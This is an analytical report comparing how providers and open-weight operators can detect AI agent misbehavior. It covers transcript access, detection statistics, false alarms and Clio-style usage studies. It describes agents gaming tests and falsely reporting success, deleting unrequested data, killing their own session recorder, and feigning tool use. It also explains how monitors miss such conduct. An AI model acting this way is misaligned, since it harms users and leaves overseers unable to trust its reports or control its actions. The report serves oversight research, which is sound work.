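# Detecting agent misbehavior: provider transcript monitoring compared with open-weight deployment

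## Agent transcripts, provider access and open weights

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. People use agents to repair software, operate computers and answer customers. Sometimes an agent misbehaves, meaning it does something that neither its user nor its developer asked for or would have approved. Misbehavior is easy to overlook because the agent can still report success at the end of a run that went wrong. The best evidence is usually the transcript, the record of what the agent read, wrote and did during one run, or session.

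Who can read an agent's transcripts depends on where the model runs. Some companies, called providers, keep their models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. A provider handles all its customers' sessions and can in principle search them together. Other developers publish their models' weights (parameters) for anyone to download. Operators, the people or organizations that set up agents, can then run the model without the developer, and the transcripts end up on many unconnected machines.

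### What a transcript contains

In a hypothetical session, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in a program that prints invoices, then run the project's tests. The agent calls a tool that returns the contents of the relevant file. It changes one line and calls the shell to run the tests. The output shows that 41 tests passed and one, about refunds, failed. In its written reasoning, the agent attributes the failure to an outdated test. It edits the test file so that the refund test no longer runs, then reruns the tests and gets 41 passes and one skip. In its closing message, the agent tells the programmer that the rounding error is gone and all tests pass.

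The message is false. The transcript shows the failed test and the edit that suppressed it a few lines earlier, but a programmer who reads only the message won't know about either. Real sessions are longer. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 agent runs and wrote each one as a series of steps, each with a thought, an action and an observation (whatever the environment returned). Software repairs took 28 steps on average and terminal tasks 33, and the longest runs reached 200. In 84.1% of the failed runs in those two fields, the last step looked correct on its own.

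When the programmer uses a provider's model, the model runs on the provider's servers, while a program called the harness runs on the programmer's machine. The harness sends the instruction, and the model replies with text requesting a command. The harness runs the command locally and includes the output in its next request. The provider therefore has access to the instruction, the reasoning, the tool calls, the results and the false closing message. Harnesses usually resend the earlier conversation with each request, but a long session can exceed the length limit. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents over simulated weeks, using a harness that dropped the oldest history once the text passed 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A provider would have to combine several requests to see the whole of such a session.

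The provider also does not see files on the programmer's machine that the agent did not open, the effects of a command that prints nothing, or anything that happens afterwards. If a customer gets the wrong refund a week later and the programmer finds the skipped test, the provider will not know unless someone reports it.

The operator may also hold a copy of the transcript. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code stores transcripts as plain text on the user's machine, for 30 days by default. The provider's and operator's copies can differ in how much of the model's reasoning they include. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) let automated graders read the models' full reasoning when looking for misaligned actions, and noted that outsiders have no access to it. An operator who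 runs an open-weight model locally has all of the reasoning, because the operator's own machine generates it. However, an agent can interfere with a local record. In one run that Rahman's team audited, the agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

### Misbehavior and misuse

Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. To make room, it deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. The build completed and the run counted as a success, but the deletion was misbehavior because nobody had asked for it.

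Misuse is harmful activity that the user intends and the model assists. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. A joint report on Chinese AI models by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cites press accounts that the attacker used an open-source tool for probing computer systems, powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If those accounts are correct, the software did what the attacker intended.

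An attacker who misuses an agent has good reason to hide the session and to choose a model that nobody monitors. When an agent misbehaves, the user is often the victim and would gladly report the problem, but may never find out about it. A search for misuse can often start from the user's instruction, which may reveal the purpose. A search for misbehavior has to compare what the user asked for with what the agent did, because an instruction like "Build this project" shows no sign of the problem.

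### Why tests before release miss some of it

Williams and colleagues list three weaknesses of the tests developers usually run before releasing a model: they cover too few situations, they rely on prompts unlike those of ordinary users, and models can often recognize them. To measure the third, the team had a model sort records into tests and real traffic. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

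An agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, accounts and outside services, and rebuilding all of these for a test may be infeasible. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk causing the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's researchers tried an intermediate approach in which a new model wrote the next response in real conversations with an older model. The method has had one clear success, though only in hindsight. GPT-5.1 habitually used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and the team concluded that auditing replayed conversations would have exposed this before release. The method predicted the frequency of the behavior less well. For the later GPT-5.4, the replays gave 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, while real traffic contained 35.2. The team attributes most of that error to differences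 between the replay environment and the real one.

The length of a test also matters. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, 75% of them irreversible. Many happened late in a run, when the agent was short of space and cleared files or freed resources to keep going. A test that stops after ten steps would end before these late actions.

Some causes of misbehavior lie outside the current session. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes that persisted between sessions. After users had asked them to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, agents also skipped it in simulated tasks with much higher stakes. A test that starts with an empty memory cannot detect this. Behavior also varies by chance. Jin and colleagues found that, on all eight of their tasks, repeated runs of the same model in the same harness differed more from one another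 than different models or harnesses did. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be clean, and a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will probably not appear in a few hundred tests.

These studies are also tests, so longer and more realistic tests can catch some of what the usual ones miss. But the most accurate version of OpenAI's method starts from recent private conversations, so only a company that holds such records can use it.

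### Who holds the record in four arrangements

The table shows the four main ways an operator can access a model and how each affects the transcript and any repair.

| Arrangement | Who holds the transcript | Who could search across many operators | Who can withdraw or change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, for a limited time; often the operator too | The developer | The developer, for all its customers at once |
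| The same model, resold by a cloud company | The cloud company, under its own terms; often the operator too | The cloud company; the developer only if the contracts allow it | The developer and the cloud company, each within the limits of their contract |
| Open weights on a hosting company's servers | The hosting company, under its own terms; often the operator too | The hosting company, among its own customers | The hosting company, on its own servers |
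| Open weights run locally | The operator, if its software saves one | Nobody, unless operators share | Each operator, for its own copy |

Retention periods and contracts limit which transcripts a developer can search on its own service. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for storing the inputs and outputs of customers who connect their own software to its models. The company keeps data longer where the law or the enforcement of its usage rules requires it. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, which covers Claude Code, the company does not store these customers' prompts and responses after the reply, except to meet legal duties or combat misuse. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of sessions on users' machines when an organization's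 compliance tool captures them. A developer can act quickly on what it learns from a search by replacing the model on its servers or changing the standing instructions the model receives, and customers' next sessions run on the new version.

When a cloud company resells a model, the cloud company's servers handle the requests, and the model's developer may see none of them. An engineer at the developer who suspects a fault would then have to ask the cloud company to check its records, or wait for a customer to complain.

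Hosting companies serve open-weight models to customers, and some are very large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is about twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March 2026. So one company could still hold a large pool of records even when a model's weights are open. A hosting company that finds a fault can stop serving the model, but its customers can take the same weights elsewhere.

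A model's original developer can have little access to the sessions in which others use it. The home-rental company Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has no commercial agreement with Alibaba. The House committees judged that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. For the same reason, Alibaba probably learns little from those exchanges about how its model behaves.

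A model run locally can be completely cut off from its developer. IANS mentions a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network with no internet connection. A developer that discovers a fault can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the old one, and each operator decides whether and when to switch. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Operators can also alter their own copies to fix faults or remove safeguards.

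One model can appear in several rows of the table. The Chinese company Moonshot AI sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service and has also published the weights. Moonshot could find a fault in its customers' sessions that also affects every downloaded copy. Tracing a fault from a downloaded copy back to the original model is harder, because the copy may have a different name. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's models, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

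### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models are now good enough for much of the work in which agents can do damage. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led them on December 3, 2026, with a score of 337 on an index that combines many tests. The best publicly available proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A proprietary model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents in a terminal, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% for the model, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

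In a developer survey published in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Mozilla also reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, had open weights. That ranking counts only traffic routed through OpenRouter, so it leaves out the use of models on companies' own machines.

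The House committees also had trouble seeing how widely Chinese models are used, and their Republican chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, call much of the use "hard to track". The chairs released a joint report on November 20, 2026, after an investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They argue that American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese models, but three companies are too few to establish how common that is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports their broader figure, that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. Downloads don't measure use, since one download can serve millions of sessions or none. Spending doesn't measure it either, since neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything.

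## How many sessions must be seen to find a rare behavior

A provider with millions of transcripts and a researcher with a few thousand can use the same formula to work out their chances of finding a rare behavior. It has four inputs:

- N is the number of sessions that people run with the model over some period.
- s is the visible share, the fraction of those sessions that the searcher can read.
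- p is the behavior rate, the probability that any one session contains the behavior.
- r is recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags. The detector is usually a model judge, a language model that reads a transcript and decides whether something went wrong.

### The detection formula

A session counts as a find if it contains the behavior, the searcher can read it, and the judge flags it. If these three events are independent, each session has probability s·p·r of being a find, and the expected number of finds in N sessions is N·s·p·r. The probability of finding nothing is (1 − s·p·r)^N, which is very close to exp(−N·s·p·r) for rare behaviors, so the chance of at least one find is about 1 − exp(−N·s·p·r).

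Suppose people run 10 million sessions with a model, and the agent deletes files that nobody asked it to touch in one session per million, or about ten sessions in total. A provider that can read every session, using a judge with a recall of 0.8, should expect to find about eight of these deletions and has a 99.97% chance of finding at least one. If the model instead runs on its users' own machines and a researcher receives a random 0.1% of sessions, or 10,000 transcripts, the researcher has a 0.8% chance of finding a deletion with the same judge.

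For a 95% chance of detecting the behavior at least once, N·s·p·r has to be about 3, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. Here that means 3.75 million visible sessions, or 37.5% of the total. The last column of the table assumes that the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions.

| Share of sessions visible | Expected finds | Chance of at least one find | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 99.97% | 10,000 |
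| 37.5% | 3 | 95% | 3,750 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 55% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.8% | 10 |

The share of sessions that are visible matters only because it determines how many are visible. If people ran a billion sessions with the same model, seeing 0.375% of them, or 3.75 million, would be enough for a 95% chance of finding the behavior.

A behavior expected once in a set of sessions may not appear in it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That gives one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.

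Seeing a new kind of misbehavior once may also not be enough for anyone to recognize it. In their OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues assumed that they would reliably recognize a new type in their audit once it had appeared ten times. With about 700,000 sampled responses, and allowing for up to ten new types, they calculated that they could rule out only types that occur in more than 0.00286% of responses. At that rate, a type would appear about 20 times in the sample on average. By the same standard, a behavior that occurs once per million sessions would require 20 million sessions, twice as many as in the example.

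### False alarms

With full visibility and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the judge flags about 10,000 harmless sessions along with the 8 real ones, so about one flag in 1,250 is real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take a person more than 800 hours. Looking at fewer sessions reduces the work but doesn't change the proportion of real flags. The researcher with 10,000 transcripts would have about ten false flags to check and almost certainly no real one.

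Some judges raise far more false alarms than this. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its judges' thresholds at a 5% false-positive rate. Those judges look for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training by gaming the task. Reward hacking can be common enough in training for a 5% rate to be useful, but in the example the same rate would produce 500,000 false flags.

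Computer intrusion detection has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson also cites studies of industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

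For half the flags in the example to be real, the judge could wrongly flag only eight of the 10 million sessions. Adding a second stage of review is more practical. Suppose a slower and more careful judge reads only the flagged sessions, dismisses 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the real ones. People then have about 100 false cases and 7 real ones to read, which takes a day or so, but overall recall falls from 0.8 to 0.72. The second judge also has to make different mistakes from the first, or it will approve many of the same false flags. Anthropic's search of its own records also had two stages.

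### What a clean sample shows

If the researcher reads all 10,000 transcripts and finds nothing, the model may still delete files at a low rate. If that rate is p, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. So after n clean sessions, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

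For 10,000 clean sessions, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate in the example. This limit assumes that the reader would have recognized every case. If the reader recognizes only 80% of cases, the limit rises to 3.75 in 10,000. Even a reader who recognizes every case would need 3 million clean sessions to show that a behavior occurs less than once per million sessions.

The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* presents it as a reminder to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death, and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

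Samples with no failures are even less useful for deciding whether a repair has worked. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes in the same amount of time whether or not they match, because the timing of an ordinary comparison can leak information. The original and retrained models typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs each, which were too few to show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had. An operator deciding whether to switch to a corrected version of a downloaded model would have the same difficulty.

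### Ten deletions among 10,000 operators

Suppose 10,000 operators each run 1,000 of the 10 million sessions. The chance that all ten deletions happen to different operators is over 99%. Each of those ten operators sees one deletion in 1,000 sessions and cannot tell whether the model, the harness, the instructions or bad luck caused it. The other 9,990 see no deletions, and by the rule of three each can conclude only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000.

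So even if every operator kept perfect records and read them all, the ten deletions would still look like unrelated accidents. A provider with the same sessions could compare the eight deletions it found. If the agent had run out of disk space before most of them, the provider might notice, and could then search for other sessions in which space ran low. It would also know that the eight came from 10 million sessions, and could check whether the rate changed after an update.

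### When reporting beats sampling

Operators can also report only the sessions that go wrong. If each of the ten deletions has a one-in-ten chance of being noticed and reported, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. To match that by random sharing, operators would have to share about 13% of all their sessions, or 1.3 million transcripts. Reporting is much more efficient because operators pick out sessions where they noticed a problem, while almost every randomly shared session is harmless.

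One in ten is an assumption, but the reporting of drug reactions suggests that it is in a plausible range. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. If operators reported 6% of deletions, the chance of at least one report would be 46%.

Severe harm doesn't guarantee a report. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% reached the national monitoring program. In an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one center, 71.6% of cases were reported. With ten events, the chance of at least one report would be 34% at the Canadian rate and nearly 100% at the Australian rate. Making reporting routine could therefore help more than a large increase in random sharing.

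A single report can look like an isolated accident, and at a one-in-ten reporting rate the chance of two or more reports is only 26%. Estimating how often the behavior occurs also requires knowing how many sessions took place, and for downloaded models usually nobody does.

Operators can report only the harm they notice. Someone who loses a directory will probably notice sooner or later, but a programmer whose agent skipped a failing test and said that all tests passed may never find out. If one operator in ten notices a hidden failure and one in ten of those reports it, the chance that ten such failures produce any report is just under 10%. If nobody notices, the only way to find the failure is to search the transcripts.

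### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats sessions as independent, but misbehavior can come in bursts. Agents that keep notes between sessions, like those in the study by Liang and colleagues, can carry a bad habit from one task to the next. Suppose the ten expected deletions come in an average of two bursts of five, each on one operator's machines. The provider's chance of finding at least one deletion falls from 99.97% to 86%, because 14% of such periods have no burst. Bursts matter more when each operator shares either all of its sessions or none. If ten of the 10,000 operators share everything, the chance of finding a deletion is about 0.2%, compared with 0.8% when the same number of sessions is drawn at random from all operators.

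The judge's errors can also be related. If it misses one deletion because the command looked routine, it will probably miss similar ones. In the extreme case, a recall of 0.8 could mean an 80% chance that the judge can recognize this behavior at all. The provider's chance of finding the behavior would then be at most 80%, however many sessions it searched, so using a different judge would help more than searching another 10 million transcripts.

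Recall also tends to be lower for subtle behavior, because a judge has less to notice when an agent weakens a test than when it erases a directory. At a recall of 0.1, a provider that sees all 10 million sessions would detect one case on average, and would have a 63% chance of detecting at least one. Lowering the judge's threshold for flagging a session would raise recall but also produce more false flags.

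The rate of a behavior varies between sessions. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, long-running models' persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. Rates can also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that, in a typical category, misbehavior varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during that time.

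This variation does little harm if the visible sessions are a random sample, because p can then represent the average rate. It can even help someone who knows which sessions to search. If all ten deletions occur in the 1% of sessions where disk space runs low, the rate there is one in 10,000, and searching 37,500 of those sessions is enough for a 95% chance of finding one.

Real samples are seldom random. People who choose to publish their sessions probably differ from those who don't, and a company handling confidential data may share nothing. Providers' samples have gaps too. For its main experiments, the OpenAI team used ChatGPT conversations only from users who let their data be used to improve models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from customers' own software and sessions with the coding agent Codex. If a behavior occurs only in the excluded sessions, s is zero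 for that behavior, even if the searcher reads every other session.

### Forecasting from small samples

Researchers have also tried to estimate how often rare behaviors occur without waiting to observe them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model can give different answers to the same query. A query that the model refuses almost every time might still produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. An ordinary test records one answer per query, so it usually misses the harmful one. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability.

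The method forecasts the risk of the worst query in a set much larger than the one tested. It measures the probability q that each test query elicits the behavior and converts q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. S is the fraction of queries that score above a given ψ. For many distributions, statistical theory predicts that ln S falls roughly in a straight line at high scores, so the method fits ln S = aψ + b to the ten highest scores, where a is negative. The worst of n queries should lie near S = 1/n, which gives a score of −(ln n + b)/a. Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast.

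Jones's team tested this on generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some misses were much larger, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

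The team also generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how often instructions would make it prefer the misaligned answer, using only samples of instructions that had not done so. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. But choosing an answer from a list is very different from deleting files during a real task, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's answers may not match its behavior on open-ended prompts.

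To use the method, a tester has to define the behavior in advance and draw test queries from the same distribution as real use. The tester also needs either many answers to each query or access to the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation for agents. Software repairs in Rahman and colleagues' collection averaged 28 steps, so running 1,000 such tasks 100 times each would take about 2.8 million steps, with the files and tools reset before every run.

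Later methods need fewer samples, and several depend on access that open weights provide. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training, then reverse the change and exaggerate the reversal until failures are frequent enough to count. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labeled runs, the method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses its internal signals to decide which partly written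 answers to continue.

These methods could let an outside researcher measure a known failure in an open-weight model without collecting millions of sessions. They don't help much with a failure that nobody has thought to define, and a researcher can't learn from the weights what people ask the model to do. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to release in 2023 and 2024, as a substitute for that information. Forecasts of misbehavior rates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The team cautions that public data would need separate testing for agents.

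## Usage studies that summarize millions of provider conversations

Providers hold the kind of recent private conversations that made OpenAI's forecasts more accurate, but they have far too many for people to read, and the contents are often sensitive. In December 2024, Anthropic published a method for studying such conversations in bulk, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude summarizes each conversation, the system groups the summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of the groups. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and used it for two large studies of agents. In 2026, the company let three outside research groups ask their own questions of the data.

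### From conversations to named clusters

Clio starts with a sample of conversations, usually random, and extracts attributes called facets from each. An ordinary program can compute some facets, such as the number of messages. For others, a small model reads the conversation and answers a question like "What task is the user asking for?" in a sentence or two. For the programmer with the faulty invoices, the answer might be that the user wanted to fix a rounding error in a billing program.

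Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then divides the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It places k centers among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Analysts choose k to suit the size of the sample, and it can be in the thousands. The request about the rounding error would probably be grouped with other requests to debug financial software.

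A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, along with some from neighboring clusters for contrast, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description. Thousands of titles are too many to browse, so Clio groups the clusters into broader ones, again with k-means and a model, until there are at most a few dozen at the top. An analyst can open a broad cluster to see the narrower ones inside it, or color a map of the clusters by another facet, such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

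Clio protects privacy at four points in this process. The model that answers the facet questions is told to leave out names and other private details. After clustering, the system discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The model that names the clusters is also told to omit private information. Finally, an auditing model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

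Anthropic runs a different version of Clio for safety work. According to Tamkin and colleagues, this version omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit because it is meant to find accounts that break the rules. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that a small number of authorized staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Outside researchers have had only the research version.

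Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations with this method would cost about $49, nearly all of it for extracting facets. The method also doesn't depend on Claude. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built working copies with three families of open-weight models for *CLIOPATRA*, a study of the method's privacy. A hosting company could run such a copy on its customers' sessions. Someone with a single machine could run one too, but would have only their own sessions to summarize.

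The facet determines what an analyst can find. If the question is about the user's task, the invoice session looks like thousands of ordinary bug fixes, and the first step removes the skipped test from the data. To have a chance of finding the skipped test, the analyst would have to ask about the agent's conduct, such as whether it did anything the user had not requested.

### Tests and early uses in 2024

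Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on made-up conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide each into narrower topics, write requests on those topics in 15 languages, and continue the conversations. Clio summarized and clustered the resulting 19,476 conversations without knowing the categories, then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second collection about harmful or unethical topics. The team attributes the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlapping categories.

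The test was good evidence that Clio could recover common topics. But the categories averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so it doesn't show whether Clio would find something that happened ten times. The researchers also checked 200 summaries of real conversations by hand and judged 96% accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Agent sessions are often long, so this weakness may matter more for them.

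The team tested the privacy safeguards on 5,000 real conversations, using a model to score how identifiable the people in them were. The model flagged private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. It was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples, half of which contained fictional private details that the researchers had planted.

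Clio's safety runs also exposed misuse that could be detected only by comparing accounts. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was within the rules, but the size of the cluster led staff to a network of automated accounts, which they removed. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play.

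Anthropic also used Clio to look for harms that nobody had anticipated. When the company released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which it did so. They used the results to refine safety measures and act against accounts that broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues describe no case from these runs in which Claude itself misbehaved.

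Anthropic used Clio to help find mistakes in its existing classifiers, which flagged rule-breaking conversations. The team had Claude score a sample of 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the average score in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and discussions of combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Because the team treated Claude's scores as correct, the comparison could not reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers shared.

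### Two studies of agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the same approach to study how much freedom people give agents. It drew on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which lets customers connect their own software to Claude, and on data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions.

Claude judged that 80% of the API tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. It judged 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000 calls in the sample, to be irreversible. An irreversible action can be what the user wanted, such as sending an email to a customer, so the figure estimates how often a mistake would be hard to undo, not how often agents made one.

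Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That works when the user can see the problem, but they may miss an inconspicuous edit to a test file among dozens of other actions.

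In the same study, 32% of users' interruptions of Claude Code were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These categories may well include some misbehavior, but they don't distinguish an agent that deleted the wrong directory from one that misunderstood a variable name.

Anthropic could not tell security tests from real use in the riskiest clusters of API calls, though it believes many of these cases were tests. The highest-scoring example involved building hidden ways to steal access keys and disguising them as ordinary software features. Anthropic also had no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into sessions. Claude could read the instructions and history sent with a tool call, but the analysis could not follow what the agent did afterwards. The study probably overestimates human involvement, because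 in manual checks Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent therefore made most of the detailed choices in which it could go wrong.

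Misbehavior could easily escape this kind of analysis because of how the study measured success. The study counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, a saved code change or the user's confirmation. The invoice session could have all three if the programmer believes the closing message, saves the change and thanks the agent. It would then count as a verified success unless the model reading the transcript noticed the edit to the test file.

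The researchers also measured signs of failure, including errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and user complaints. When sessions ran into trouble, people who seemed to be novices at the task gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A provider could use signs like these to choose which sessions to examine, although most of them probably reflect ordinary difficulty.

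Anthropic acknowledges that the study could not observe what happened after a session, such as whether anyone used the code. The study also left out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person in the conversation, although this was a substantial share of activity. Those sessions would be particularly useful for studying misbehavior because nobody is present to interrupt the agent. The researchers add that their classifiers are hard to validate because many sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

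### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Until 2026, only Anthropic's staff could query Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

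Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how outside research groups studied conversations from Claude's users without seeing the raw conversations. The work began in February. Each group signed an agreement and submitted a proposal with the questions it wanted Claude to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's staff helped put the questions in a form the system could run. The groups then tried them on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations, and revised the questions. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran each group's final questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Its staff checked every cluster description before handing over the results, which the groups had about 60 days to analyze.

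The pilot covered people on Free, Pro and Max plans but excluded Team and Enterprise plans and all API customers, so it had no data on the agents that businesses build into their own products. Stanford and Oxford studied chatbot conversations from Claude.ai. METR studied Claude Code sessions only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

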